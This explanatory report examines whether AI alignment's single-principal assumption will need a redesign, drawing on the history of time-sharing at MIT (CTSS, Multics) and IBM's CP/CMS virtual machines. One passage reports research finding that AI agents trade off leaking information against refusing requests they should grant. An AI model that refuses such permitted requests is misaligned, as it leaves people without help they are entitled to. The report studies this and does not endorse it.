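# When Computing Dropped the One-User Assumption, and What It Suggests for AI Alignment

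## The one-user assumption in computing and in AI alignment

Designers of early operating systems, text editors and databases usually assumed one user or one machine, and several of those systems needed rebuilding when more users or machines arrived. For example, a program with a computer to itself can write anywhere in memory, start a tape drive at any moment and run until its calculation ends without affecting anyone else. When a second person's program shares the machine, the first program, though unchanged and correct for a single user, can overwrite the second person's work, read data from a tape into the middle of it, or hold the processor for an hour while the second person waits. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) listed all three hazards in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, while building a system at MIT that let several people use one computer at once from typewriters. Some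 of the remedies were in the hardware. MIT fitted its IBM 7090 with a clock that could interrupt a running program, and with a special mode that protected memory and intercepted any attempt by a user's program to start input or output.

AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want them to do, may go through a similar change. In much of this work, researchers picture one person instructing one system. But companies are putting language models into team workflows and office tools, where the same assistant takes requests from people with different jobs and wishes. How well the history of computing predicts what happens next depends on the details of that history and on what "one user" means in each field.

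In this report, a principal is a person or body that a system acts for and whose instructions or preferences it takes into account. This is close to the usage in economics, which *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) follows in calling whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever takes it on the agent. The report does not use the broader sense from computer security, in which any participant that holds authority is a principal. *AuthorityLens* (2026), for example, uses that sense when it counts an AI assistant and an automatic reviewer as principals alongside the user.

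The single-principal assumption is the modelling choice to treat an AI system as serving one principal with one coherent set of preferences. People can make this choice without believing that it describes the world. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even an ordinary AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) may answer to its developer, the organisation that deploys it, an operator and an end user. These parties may want different things.

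The one-user assumption enters language models during training, through the conversation format and the reward. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes the usual conversation template as having one slot for standing instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant's replies, so if two people address the model, the software has to put both people's messages in the user slot and add their names as text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward to those comparisons and train the model on it. The reward is typically one number per answer, regardless of who made the comparisons.

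### The argument from precedent

Set out premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

1. Computing once assumed a single user or a single machine, and later dropped the assumption.
2. Patches to the old systems failed.
3. Computing therefore needed new designs.
4. Alignment work, with its single principal, resembles early computing in the respects that mattered.
5. So alignment methods for one principal will need rebuilding for many.

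Parts of this have already been published. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces the process, the separate environment in which a modern operating system runs each program, to the sharing of machines in the 1960s. It finds no deliberate counterpart in the agents it examines, where the results of successive tool calls all go into the same context, the text that the model reads. For several users, it suggests, the surrounding software would have to keep a separate session and workspace for each. This is a sensible use of the precedent, but it falls well short of line 5 because it would leave the model and its training unchanged.

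The step from line 2 to line 3 is weaker than it looks. In *System Requirements for Multiple-Access, Time-shared Computers*, Corbató wrote that one could create a general-purpose shared system on most computers of the day, then added that none of them was well designed for it, so either side could quote him. The argument lacks a name for the cases in between, where the old system survives with something new underneath it. The terms that follow, and the distinctions between them, are this reference's own.

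Suppose a doctor who has always worked alone, with one appointment diary and one consulting room, takes on a partner. The partner could write in the same diary in green ink. This is a *patch*, a local repair that leaves a system's interfaces and structure as they were. Or each doctor could keep a diary as if practising alone, while a receptionist works out who gets the room. The receptionist is an *added layer*, a new component beneath or around an old system that lets the old system run almost unchanged. Or the practice could replace the diaries with bookings by room and hour, which means copying out every existing appointment in a new form. This is a *redesign*, a change to the basic structure or interfaces, after which people must rewrite or drop the old parts. The argument moves directly from the failure of patches to a redesign, without considering an added layer.

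Line 4 has a difficulty of its own, because "serving several people" covers more than one job. The two doctors keep their patients' notes in separate locked cabinets. This is *isolation*, keeping each user's data and actions from affecting the others'. They own one ultrasound scanner, and when both want it at ten o'clock the more urgent patient goes first. This is *arbitration*, deciding by a fixed rule whose request to serve when requests conflict. But the practice also has a single front door, which has to close at some hour, and one doctor wants five o'clock and the other eight. Whatever they settle on, both must live with it. Forming one choice for a group whose members want different outcomes is *aggregation*, and no quantity of locked cabinets will do it. (Arbitration can shade into aggregation. If the senior partner always has the final word on closing time, a fixed rule has settled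 the matter, though perhaps not to the junior partner's satisfaction.)

Corbató and Saltzer (1968) made an older, related distinction, using "multiplexing" for the automatic allocation of resources and "sharing" for the conscious exchange of programs and data. Neither requires users to want the same thing or to accept one outcome in place of the several they wanted.

Yang and colleagues put the difference between one principal and several in symbols. With one principal, each possible action *a* has a utility *u(a)*, a number for how well it serves that principal, and the system picks the action with the highest number. With *N* principals, the system picks the action that maximises

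w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

subject to rules about whose instructions take precedence and who may see what. The rules do the work of arbitration and isolation. The weights *w*, which settle how much each person's utility counts, carry the aggregation, and they come from outside the formula. Somebody has to choose them. In the tests that go with the paper, on which even strong models still slip when users conflict, the designers fixed the priorities beforehand. They describe this candidly as a test of compliance with explicit rules, and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to later work.

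The analogy could fail in two ways. Computing may have only added layers to its systems in cases where the argument claims it redesigned them. Or it may have redesigned them, but for isolation and arbitration, in which case we could learn little about aggregation from the precedents.

### Whether one principal should come first

The argument matters because alignment researchers disagree about where to begin. Yang and colleagues call the move to several principals "a qualitative shift in problem formulation" and think it needs new training objectives as well as new tests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a problem of many interacting parties from the start, because many people have interests in a system and those interests sometimes conflict.

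*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) provides some evidence for this side from a mild case, in which agents have only one principal but must deal with other people on that principal's behalf. It reports that the prevailing objective, helping whoever is speaking, already goes wrong there. A special prompt reduces some failures, and so does training a small model to imitate a prompted larger one. But these remedies, like reinforcement learning on a single reward, only move models along a trade-off between leaking information they should withhold and refusing requests they should grant. This is roughly what line 2 would predict, though the failure of three methods to escape the trade-off doesn't show that every patch would fail.

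Andrew Critch said that about half his motive for writing the 2020 essay *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* was concern that alignment research usually deals with one human and one AI system, which he called "single/single", and that progress on this is inadequate for preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He scored research areas out of ten, entirely subjectively by his own account, for how much they help prevent such a catastrophe. Preference learning, which infers what a person wants, got 1, and computational social choice, the study of procedures for collective decisions, got 7. But interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, got 8, although he classed it as single/single. He called single/single work "a good first step" toward the case of many people and many systems, but complained that researchers had taken this attitude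 before. People who worked on making AI more capable also saw their work as a step toward safe applications, and in his view they gave too little thought in advance to what safety would require.

Critics of the one-user picture also point to everyday cases between a single user and the whole of humanity. A household robot might answer to two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it can't please all of them all the time. These critics argue that the difficulty isn't only in finding out what the family wants. A system can serve a common interest when everyone gains from agreeing, as drivers do about which side of the road to use, but most households may have no such interest most of the time.

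Korinek and Balwit instead distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted wants a program that screens résumés without racial bias. He leaves race out of the training data, but the program still picks it up from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. In another, Mark builds a recommender to keep people engaged on a social network, and keeps running it after he learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation. The recommender does exactly what Mark wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering would have helped Ted but would not solve the problem with Mark's system, so Korinek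 and Balwit look to laws, social norms and markets to achieve social alignment, along with new norms that apply directly to AI systems. If they are right, some of the problems that arise when a system affects many people are not defects in alignment methods, and rebuilding the methods would not fix them.

The opposite view came up repeatedly in replies to Critch and in similar discussions, and seems fairly common among alignment researchers. Nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful system reliably do what even one person wants. A system that fails at this may do things that no one wants, and then it hardly matters how its developers weighed one user against another. Some add that a solution to the many-person problem must include a solution to the one-person problem. They say a developer who can build an agent that does what one person wants can go on to build one that helps two people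 draw up a contract, within limits set by a third.

In a more precise version of this view, aligning a system with a group is harder overall than aligning it with one person, but most of the difficulty may lie in getting a system to follow anyone at all. If so, little work will remain once a system reliably follows someone, and that work can wait. People who doubt that a group has a common interest expect a lot of work to remain. No one has measured how much, and it is hard to see how anyone could before solving the one-person case.

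There is also an institutional answer, which is probably a bigger problem for the argument from precedent than any estimate of difficulty. A firm or a government could presumably use any method that aligns a system with a person. A board debates, votes and gives the system one instruction, which the system carries out as it would for an individual. In the terms above, the board is an added layer that does the aggregation, and the single-principal system runs almost unchanged beneath it. This works where such a body exists and has time to meet. It does not work for an assistant in a team chat that receives conflicting requests from two people who have not spoken to each other, because there is no board to decide between them.

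If aligning AI with several principals requires an added layer, researchers can start with one person and lose little. If it requires a redesign, they will later have to rewrite or abandon some of what they are building now, and the amount will grow the longer they wait.

### Four questions for each case

To count as evidence on that point, the cases need the same treatment, and so the same four questions go to each:

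1. What did the old design assume?
2. What broke when more users or machines arrived?
3. What did designers rebuild, and what did they keep?
4. What did the change cost?

The first is there because "one user" is a slippery phrase. It can mean one person at a keyboard, one program in memory, or one machine that holds the only copy of some data, and a system can drop one of these assumptions while keeping another. The answer to the third bears most directly on the argument. A case in which old programs went on running almost untouched counts against the need for redesign, even if everything beneath them was new. (It also helps to remember that people write histories of the systems that changed, so any collection of famous cases will tend to overstate how often a rebuild was necessary.)

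The list should include what users lose, because even a successful change can take something from every user. When *n* people asked the MIT system for service at once, each could expect on average only 1/*n* of the computer's effective speed. Corbató and colleagues thought this would not greatly hinder people debugging their programs, because each response needed little computation and because removing a single bug with the methods used on most large machines usually took several hours, if not a whole day.

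## Time-sharing at MIT with CTSS and Multics

Before time-sharing, programmers at MIT's Computation Center handed in a deck of punched cards and came back hours later for a printout. If one card had a typing mistake, the job stopped and the programmer had to queue again. In his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Corbató recalled that this had "all the glamour and excitement" of leaving clothes at a laundromat. In the spring of 1961, he began work on an alternative, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), with two staff programmers at the Center, Marjorie Merwin (later Daggett) and Robert Daley.

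The CTSS developers started with an IBM 709, which MIT's Computation Center replaced with the faster 7090 in 1962 and upgraded to a 7094 by 1963. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) describes how people ordinarily used these machines. A small auxiliary computer copied card decks onto tape. Then a batch monitor, a program that runs jobs one after another, read the next job from the tape, loaded it into memory, ran it and wrote the output to a second tape for printing. MIT used IBM's FORTRAN Monitor System (FMS). A short routine loaded with each job stopped it if it overran its time estimate. Otherwise, the job had all 32,768 36-bit words of memory, every tape drive and the processor until it ended.

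This design was reasonable for a machine that ran one job at a time. A program that looped wasted its owner's time allowance, and one that overwrote memory spoiled its own results. When people's wishes conflicted, the operators settled the matter. For example, IBM, which had supplied the computer on generous terms, kept a job at the Center that calculated yacht handicaps, because its president raced yachts. The operators had instructions to stop whatever was running and run that job immediately.

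### Why a second program causes trouble

To share the machine, CTSS needed a *supervisor*, the protected part of an operating system that controls memory, input and output, and processor time. Programmers later called it the kernel. But on the 709 as IBM sold it, a supervisor could not protect itself or its users. Suppose Ann's program and Ben's program are both in memory.

The processor carries out one instruction at a time. The supervisor is a program too, so it can do nothing while the processor is running a user's program. If that program enters an infinite loop, the supervisor never regains control and the other users wait forever.

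If a bug makes one user's program write past the end of a table, it can overwrite another user's program or, just as easily, the supervisor. Overwriting the supervisor stops everyone's work.

Input and output make things worse because, once a program gives a command to a data channel, the channel moves words between a device and memory without the processor. Data from Ann's tape can therefore still be arriving after her turn has ended. And once everyone's files are on one disk, a write command with the wrong position can destroy Ben's files on a day when he isn't using the computer.

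A less obvious problem arises when the supervisor sets Ann's program aside and later brings it back to a different part of memory. The program's instructions refer to locations by number, and those numbers are now wrong. A loader can correct the ones written into the program. But as Corbató and colleagues noted, the processor's registers may also contain addresses halfway through a run, and the supervisor can't distinguish those from ordinary numbers.

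### The hardware MIT ordered from IBM

The hardware had to catch these mistakes because the supervisor could not run while the processor was running the faulty program. IBM would build non-standard features for customers who asked for a price quote, and *IBM 7094 Hardware Modifications for CTSS (RPQs)* lists the ones on MIT's machines.

An *interval timer* dealt with the loop. It added one to a particular memory location 60 times a second, and when the count overflowed, the hardware interrupted the program and passed control to the supervisor. Engineers call this a trap. To give Ann a turn of 200 milliseconds, the supervisor set the count twelve short of overflowing.

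The timer couldn't break one kind of loop. The 7094's XEC instruction told the processor to carry out the instruction at a given address. If a programmer pointed XEC at its own address, the processor looped too tightly for any interrupt to get in. An operator then had to reset the machine by hand, and everyone logged in lost their work. The staff told users not to do this, but at least one did it by accident while running a large symbolic integration program.

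Protection registers guarded against stray writes. In the user manual, *The Compatible Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and colleagues (1963) explain that the modified machine treated memory as 128 blocks of 256 words. Two registers held the numbers of the first and last blocks the running program could use. With limits of 40 and 59, for example, a program could use words 10,240 to 15,359, and any attempt to go outside them caused a trap.

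A *relocation register* let a program keep working when it was brought back to a different place in memory. The register stored an offset, measured in blocks, which the hardware added to every address when it was used. If the supervisor brought Ann's program back four blocks higher, it raised the offset by four, which shifted every address up by 1,024 words, including those her program had computed.

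The trap on input and output instructions protected other people's devices and files by forcing all input and output to go through the supervisor. The machine also trapped attempts to change the registers, since otherwise a program could have widened its own limits. To call the supervisor, a program deliberately attempted a forbidden jump into the supervisor's memory, giving the name of the service it needed. The hardware trapped the jump, and the supervisor looked up the name and ran the right routine.

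In the experimental system, the supervisor took up 5,000 words of memory and left 27,000 for users, who already had programs written for the full 32,768. MIT ordered a second bank of the same size so that the supervisor could occupy one bank and leave all of the other to users' programs.

The group first demonstrated CTSS in November 1961, before it had all this hardware. To keep users apart, the system held only one user's program in memory at a time and wrote it to tape when its turn ended. In 1963 CTSS still kept one program in memory at a time, but it used a disk instead of tape. Later, to save time, the supervisor left parts of a large program in memory while a small one ran, and relied on the protection registers to prevent the small program from accessing them.

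### Deciding whose turn comes next

The timer let the supervisor take the processor away from any program, but the supervisor still needed a rule for choosing which program to run next. The obvious rule, giving each user a turn in order, works well if all the programs fit in memory together. In CTSS they usually didn't, so switching users meant writing one program out to the disk and reading another in. Past a certain number of users, the machine would have spent so much time swapping that service collapsed for everyone at once.

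Corbató's answer, in the 1962 paper, was a row of queues numbered from 0 upwards. The supervisor always serves the lowest-numbered queue with anyone in it. A program in queue ℓ gets a turn of up to 2^ℓ quanta, where a quantum is the basic unit of processor time. It starts in queue

ℓ₀ = ⌊log₂(⌊w_p / w_q⌋ + 1)⌋

where w_p is the size of the program in words, w_q is the number of words the machine can swap out and in during one quantum, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

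In 1963 a quantum lasted about 200 milliseconds, and a response took at least an eighth of a second for every thousand words in the program. If swapping accounts for all of that, w_q is about 1,600. For a program of 1,000 words, w_p / w_q is less than one, so the rule takes the logarithm of 1, and the program starts in queue 0 with a turn of one quantum, or 0.2 seconds. For a program of 12,000 words, the ratio is 7.5, so the rule takes the logarithm of 8, and the program starts in queue 3 with a turn of eight quanta, or 1.6 seconds. Swapping the larger program takes about 1.5 seconds, so with a turn of only 0.2 seconds, the machine would spend far more time swapping it than running it.

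If the larger program still hasn't responded to its user after 1.6 seconds, the supervisor moves it to the end of queue 4, where its next turn will last 3.2 seconds. If someone types a command that needs a small program, that program runs first. A long calculation therefore moves to higher-numbered queues, where it waits longer but spends less of its time on swapping.

Corbató and colleagues argued that under this scheme a program always runs for at least as long as its swap takes, so at least half of the machine's time goes to useful work. (This is slightly overstated because of the rounding. A program of 16,000 words also starts in queue 3, but it takes 2 seconds to swap and runs for only 1.6.) They also liked that the rule depended on the size and behaviour of programs rather than on "the declarations (or hopes) of each user", so a user could not get a better place by claiming to be in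 a hurry.

This rule puts users with large or long jobs at a disadvantage. If ten users in queue 0 each use a full quantum and come back two seconds later with another request, together they use 10 × 0.2 = 2 seconds of processor time every two seconds, and nothing in queue 1 or above runs. The 1962 paper acknowledges this problem and the limits of the existing equipment. If programs of every size were to get some service, the 7090 with a disk could conservatively support four users, one of whom might wait 32 seconds for a trivial reply. With the fastest drums of the day, which were quicker storage devices than disks, it could have given 120 users the same response times, but it would not have done more computing in total.

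No scheduling rule could get round that limit, so the staff eventually had to restrict the number of users. Richard Mills, who ran the computer at Project MAC, the laboratory that MIT set up in 1963 to develop time-sharing, told Walden that they set a number of people who could expect acceptable service. Anyone beyond that number could log in on standby, and CTSS logged them out if responses slowed. Mills and his colleagues preferred to serve fewer people well. Scheduling and restricting users were both forms of arbitration, and neither required two users to accept the same result.

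### The password file

None of the special hardware in CTSS prevented the worst isolation failure that Corbató described. CTSS gave each user a directory of files and let only one person at a time log in to it. The system's own files were in the same kind of directory. They included the list of everybody's passwords and the message of the day, which CTSS typed out to each user at login.

Eventually about a dozen programmers maintained the system, and because it ran almost continuously, they had to change its files while people were using it. The rule that only one person could log in to the system directory at a time slowed their work, so they persuaded Corbató to let several of them log in at once and assured him that they would be careful.

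The text editor relied on the rule of one person per directory, but nobody remembered this. The editor kept the text being edited in a temporary file, and it used the same name for that file every time. This was safe with only one person per directory. One afternoon in 1966, two people edited files in the system directory at the same time. Presumably one was editing the password list and the other the message of the day, and because both used the same temporary file, the editor saved the password list as the message of the day. From then on, anyone who logged in received the complete list of passwords.

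Accounts of what followed differ. Corbató said in his lecture that the passwords kept appearing for 15 or 20 minutes, until a conscientious user telephoned the system administrator, and that the staff then spent twelve hours changing passwords. Van Vleck, who helped change them, remembered that a user named Bill Mathews saw the passwords coming out and deliberately crashed the machine with the XEC instruction at five o'clock on a Friday. Van Vleck also traces the practice of storing passwords only in scrambled form to this incident.

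As far as anyone has reported, the timer, the registers and the traps all worked that afternoon. The fault was in the editor, an ordinary program that had worked correctly for years and that no one had changed. Corbató's lesson was that people forget early assumptions as a system acquires new features and uses. Letting several programmers into one directory was a patch that failed, but another patch would have fixed the problem by giving the editor a different temporary file name for each session. The hard part was knowing that the editor needed fixing, because nothing in its behaviour revealed its one-user assumption until two people used it at the same time.

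### What CTSS kept

The "compatible" in CTSS's name referred to the old batch system, FMS. FMS kept running as a *background* job, which got the processor when the people at typewriters weren't using it. According to Walden and Van Vleck, FMS ran nearly as efficiently this way as it had on a bare machine.

FMS was almost unaltered. The manual by Corbató and colleagues describes the background system as "slightly edited". Because the 7090 gave weak protection for input and output, the group had to write an intricate program to monitor what older jobs did with their devices. Many programs compiled for batch use could also run from a typewriter. The compiler for MAD, a programming language from the University of Michigan, needed little more than new routines for reading and writing files. The FORTRAN compiler was harder to adapt, so people at typewriters used a program that translated FORTRAN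 into MAD.

Because CTSS could run old batch programs, the Center did not have to move its 400 research users, and about as many students, to time-sharing all at once. Corbató later named this compatibility as one of two decisions that were key to the success of CTSS. The other was that the group could use CTSS to write new parts of CTSS. Each user had what looked like a private 7094 with one extra instruction for calling the supervisor. Robert Creasy, a member of the group, took this idea to IBM, where it led to CP-67.

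CTSS was a layer added to allow many users instead of one, without a redesign. The layer was unusually deep, since part of it was inside the processor. The work went into the new hardware, the supervisor, and the interactive programs, which Corbató found quite different to write from batch programs. People who had put up with waits of several hours under batch processing now grew restless if a response took more than a second.

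### Starting again with Multics

Even before CTSS was in service, its designers expected to replace it. The 1962 paper ends by recommending that people try out every aspect of time-sharing in prototype on existing computers, so that they can design better ones. Once people were using CTSS, being able to keep files on the machine and share them mattered more than interactive computing and remote debugging, which Van Vleck recalls the designers had expected to make the biggest difference. Users built programs that worked on one another's files, and Van Vleck and a colleague wrote one of the first electronic mail programs.

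The CTSS group wrote in their 1962 paper that they had taken great care to make each user independent of the others. Daley later said that they had done it "too perfectly", and he had to write a second version of the file system so that users could share files. Programmers working on the same problem could then use a set of common files, and users could link to files in someone else's directory. These additions worked, but they applied only to files on disk and did not change how memory was arranged.

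The memory was harder to change because CTSS used two registers to confine each program to one continuous block. If Ann and Ben want to use the same table at the same time, and the table lies some distance from Ann's program, the registers can give her access to it only by also giving her access to everything in between, which may include Ben's private data. They could each have a copy, but then they would no longer be sharing one table.

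Multics, the successor that the group designed at Project MAC, combined *segmentation* and *paging*. Segmentation replaces a program's single stretch of memory with a collection of segments, each with its own addresses starting from zero, and the hardware looks up where each one is. Ann's and Ben's programs can share a segment without sharing the rest of their memory. With paging, the hardware also divides memory into equal-sized pieces, so a segment doesn't have to be in one place or entirely in memory at any moment. In Multics a file could be a segment, so a program could refer to a word in it directly instead of calling the supervisor to read it, as CTSS required. The system therefore needed access lists and rings of protection to control who could read or change each segment.

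The group had other reasons besides sharing to start again. Corbató thought existing computers were poorly suited to time-sharing, which was a reason to want new hardware, and Mills described the changes to the 7094 as standing the machine on its head. The group's aims had also grown. *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System* describes a computer utility that would run day and night like a telephone or power system. According to *A Managerial View of the Multics System Development*, the designers also wanted to be able to change the amount of equipment without reorganising anyone's programs. The new machine was the GE 645 from General Electric, which developed Multics jointly with MIT and Bell Telephone Laboratories.

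Multics took much longer to build than CTSS. The first version of CTSS went from design to demonstration in about half a year, and MIT users had a regular service in about two years. Most of the CTSS group had moved to Multics by 1965, when design work was beginning, but the Multics developers depended on CTSS for their own programming until early 1969. Corbató gave several reasons for the delay. The hardware was new, so they had to build everything from scratch, and their success in adding to CTSS piece by piece had misled them about how hard this would be. They wrote nearly all of the system in a new language, PL/I, before anyone knew how to make a good compiler for it. The three organisations had no common head, so they took a long time to reject weak ideas. He admitted that many of their estimates "should have been called guesses".

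Bell Laboratories left the Multics project in 1969. Ken Thompson, who had worked on Multics there, started small and added ideas one at a time, and the result was Unix. Multics became a commercial product and ran at about 77 sites at its peak.

This redesign kept some of the old system. Users now shared memory, but deciding whose turn came next was still the same problem. The Multics programmers' manual refers readers to the 1962 paper for the scheduling method, which *The Scheduler* (Rappaport, Spier and Evans, 1968) adapted to share out processor time.

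CTSS still worked when its designers replaced it. It kept running on a modified 7094 until 1973, when the machine had become too expensive to maintain. Even then, some users were trying to get in a few last hours of work.

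## Virtual machines that gave every user a one-user system

While most of the CTSS group went on to design Multics, Robert Creasy left MIT for IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center, a small research group in the same building as Project MAC. There he led work on two programs, CMS and CP. CMS was an operating system for one person with a whole computer, and it made no provision for a second user. CP, the control program, made one real computer behave like many, and each user ran a copy of CMS on one of these *virtual machines*.

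CP/CMS is the strongest counterexample to the claim that serving many users requires a new design. Creasy's group had no old one-user system to preserve. They wrote CMS from scratch for one user, even though they already knew they wanted to serve many people. Creasy's *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* (1981) presents this choice as a lesson from CTSS, whose supervisor was hard to extend because its parts depended on one another. CP could share the machine among users, while CMS could serve its one user "unencumbered by the problems of sharing, allocation, and protection".

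The two programs needed a fixed boundary between them. In 1964 IBM had announced System/360, a family of computers with a common instruction set, and Creasy expected people to write many operating systems for it. The manual for the machine's instructions already defined an interface that would suit all of them. If CP behaved as the manual described, anything that ran on a real System/360 would run on a virtual one. John Harmon, who led the work on CMS, recalled that the CP programmers wouldn't discuss their work and just told his group to read the manual. His group therefore developed CMS on a real computer, with one person at the console, and moved it to a virtual machine once CP was working.

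Varian (1997), in *VM and the VM Community*, gives dates and figures for the three main versions of the control program:

| Control program | Computer | First regular use or shipment | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-40 | One modified System/360 Model 40 | January 1967 | 14 virtual machines |
| CP-67 | System/360 Model 67 | April 1967 | 60 CMS users on one computer by the last versions; 44 computers in all |
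| VM/370 | System/370 | November 1972 | 1,000 installations by the end of 1978 |

By 1989 VM/370 and its successors had 20,000 licences. IBM still offers a descendant, which its *VM History and Heritage* lists as z/VM.

### Trapping and simulating

A System/360 processor had two states. In supervisor state, a program could use every instruction. In problem state, used for ordinary applications, the hardware blocked *privileged* instructions, which affect the whole machine, such as those that start a disk or change memory protection. As on MIT's modified 7094, trying to use one caused a trap.

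An operating system normally runs in supervisor state. CP ran only itself in that state and ran everything else in problem state, including each *guest* (an operating system in a virtual machine). Most of a guest's instructions, such as additions and jumps, ran directly on the processor at full speed. Privileged instructions were handled by a method called *trap-and-simulate*. When a guest attempted one, the hardware trapped to CP, which updated its records of the virtual machine to match what the instruction would have done on a real machine, then resumed the guest.

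CP also had to keep the guests' memory apart. Every guest used addresses starting at 0, so Ann's copy of CMS and Ben's used the same addresses for different things. IBM engineers added a device to the Model 40 that translated addresses. The machine's memory of 262,144 bytes was divided into 64 pages of 4,096 bytes, and the device had an entry for each page that recorded which user the page belonged to and where it fit in that user's virtual memory.

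Suppose Ann is user 3, Ben is user 7, and both their programs read address 20,500. Counting from 0, this is byte 20 of page 5, because 5 × 4,096 + 20 = 20,500. For Ann, the device searches all its entries at once for user 3, page 5. If it finds a match at entry 41, the hardware reads the real address 41 × 4,096 + 20 = 167,956. For Ben, it searches for user 7, page 5, and finds a different entry. Only CP could change the user number, so Ann's program could not refer to Ben's page, even by mistake. If the device found no match, the hardware trapped to CP, which fetched the missing page from storage.

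### One disk read, from guest to device and back

Disks were harder because, as Creasy notes, the channels that moved data between devices and memory bypassed the address translation hardware. CP had to translate the addresses they used in software.

CP divided each real disk into *minidisks* and presented each minidisk to a guest as a complete disk. Suppose Ann's minidisk starts at cylinder 100 of a real disk (a cylinder is a set of tracks that the disk can read without moving its arm). Her copy of CMS has to read a block of a file from cylinder 3 of the minidisk into memory at address 20,500.

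1. CMS writes a short list of commands for the channel, telling it to move the arm to cylinder 3, find the block and read it into memory from address 20,500 onwards.
2. CMS issues the instruction that starts the channel. The instruction is privileged and CMS is in problem state, so the hardware traps to CP.
3. CP copies the list and corrects the copy. Cylinder 3 becomes 103, and address 20,500 becomes 167,956. CP also locks that page, so that it can't give the space to another guest while the data is arriving. If Ann's CMS had asked for a cylinder beyond the end of her minidisk, CP would have reported an error.
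4. CP starts the real channel with the corrected list and can run another guest while the disk works.
5. When the data is in memory, the channel interrupts the processor, and the hardware passes control to CP. CP unlocks the page and records that Ann's virtual machine has an interrupt waiting.
6. When Ann's machine next runs and is ready to accept interrupts, CP simulates one. It stores the details where the real hardware would have put them and starts the interrupt routine in CMS, which finds the data at address 20,500.

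CMS contains nothing about other users, and it needs nothing, because CP has changed every number that depends on them.

### Which processors allow this

Trap-and-simulate depends on the hardware to trap every instruction that CP must handle. *Formal requirements for virtualizable third generation architectures* (Popek and Goldberg, 1974) turned this into a condition that a designer can check: every sensitive instruction must also be privileged. A *sensitive* instruction is one that changes the state the control program must protect, or whose result depends on that state. If such an instruction doesn't trap, the control program cannot simulate it.

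CP-67's computer supported virtual machines, but Popek and Goldberg cite Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10 as one that could not. *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine Monitor* (Robin and Irvine, 2000) examines a later example. The Pentium's POPF instruction loads a set of flags from memory, including one that turns interrupts on or off. When an ordinary program uses POPF, the processor changes the other flags, normally leaves the interrupt flag alone, and does not trap. If a guest operating system uses POPF to turn off interrupts while it updates an important table, the interrupt flag stays the same because the guest is running without privilege. The control program doesn't detect the attempt, so it may deliver an interrupt when the table is half updated.

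The condition is sufficient for building a virtual machine system, but a processor that fails it may still be able to support one. From 1999, the company VMware ran guests on Intel processors by replacing the troublesome instructions in the guest's code just before they ran, which was more complicated than letting the hardware trap them.

### What IBM had to build, and what it cost

System/360 had the two processor states but lacked address translation. IBM's designers had a preliminary design for address translation in 1964 but left it out because they thought it was too risky. Creasy's group therefore paid for the modified Model 40, then moved to the Model 67 because it had built-in translation hardware. In 1972 IBM announced address translation for every System/370.

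CP was also new, and it had to arbitrate between users because CMS did not. Virtual machines were much better at keeping users' data separate than at keeping users from delaying each other. Early versions of CP-67 reserved space for a user's whole virtual memory at login, on a fast drum if there was room and otherwise on a slower disk. According to Varian, people began coming to work earlier and earlier to get a place on the drum. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, users who logged in when the machine was full got a place in a queue, sometimes twentieth, and could wait hours.

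Simulation was slow too. Robert Fisher, a programmer at Texas Instruments, found that one instruction in a guest was using about 15 percent of his processor. The instruction only set a register to zero, but it was privileged, so it trapped every time. Fisher replaced it with one that subtracted the register from itself. Guests that managed their own virtual memory ran slowest, because CP had to combine their translation tables with its own. Some people running MVS, one of IBM's largest operating systems, got as little as 2 percent of the throughput of a bare machine. IBM and its customers later removed much of this overhead, partly by moving some of the simulation into the processor's microcode.

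In 1971 CMS's developers also sought speed, replacing its ordinary disk instructions with much faster direct requests to CP. Adding the CP layer had left the one-user system almost unchanged, but after this change CMS could no longer run on a real computer without CP.

Meanwhile, IBM was trying a redesign on the same hardware. It announced the Model 67 in 1965 along with TSS, an ambitious new operating system for many users. Lincoln Laboratory had one of the first Model 67s, and people there said TSS took ten minutes to log in its first user and usually crashed before that. When the manager of the computer centre saw CP start in under a minute, he told IBM he wanted it instead. IBM withdrew its commitment to TSS in 1968, restored it after customers protested, and gave it up for good in 1971.

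This is good evidence that an added layer can beat a redesign, though it comes from people on the winning side. Varian was a leading member of the community of VM users, and she warns her audience to expect opinions. She acknowledges that IBM released TSS too early and that it was becoming acceptable when IBM first withdrew its commitment. Comeau, in *CP/40* (1982), writes as one of CP's designers, but he too attributes much of CP's success to its competitors' failure. His group aimed for 15 users, while the designers of TSS and Multics aimed for hundreds.

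### When two users want the same file

Suppose Ann and Ben are writing a report together, and the file is on Ann's minidisk. CP could connect the minidisk to Ben's virtual machine as well, but they could then destroy each other's work even with the hardware traps and address translation working correctly. Each user's CMS keeps a copy of the disk's directory in memory, listing the files and the blocks they occupy, and relies on nobody else changing the disk. Both copies might show block 50 as free. If Ann's CMS saves a chapter there and Ben's then saves a table in the same block, the table overwrites the chapter. If Ann's CMS writes its directory to the disk after Ben's, it also erases the record of Ben's table.

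Users could avoid this by letting only one virtual machine write to a minidisk. An exclusive minidisk belonged to one machine at a time. Many machines could safely share a read-only minidisk as long as nobody was changing it, which suited programs that everyone needed. Creasy describes a typical user as having a private disk and access to several common ones, including the one with CMS. People often shared work in progress by sending each other copies. Ann's virtual machine punched the report onto simulated cards, and Ben's read them through a simulated card reader. They then had two copies of the report and had to combine their changes by hand.

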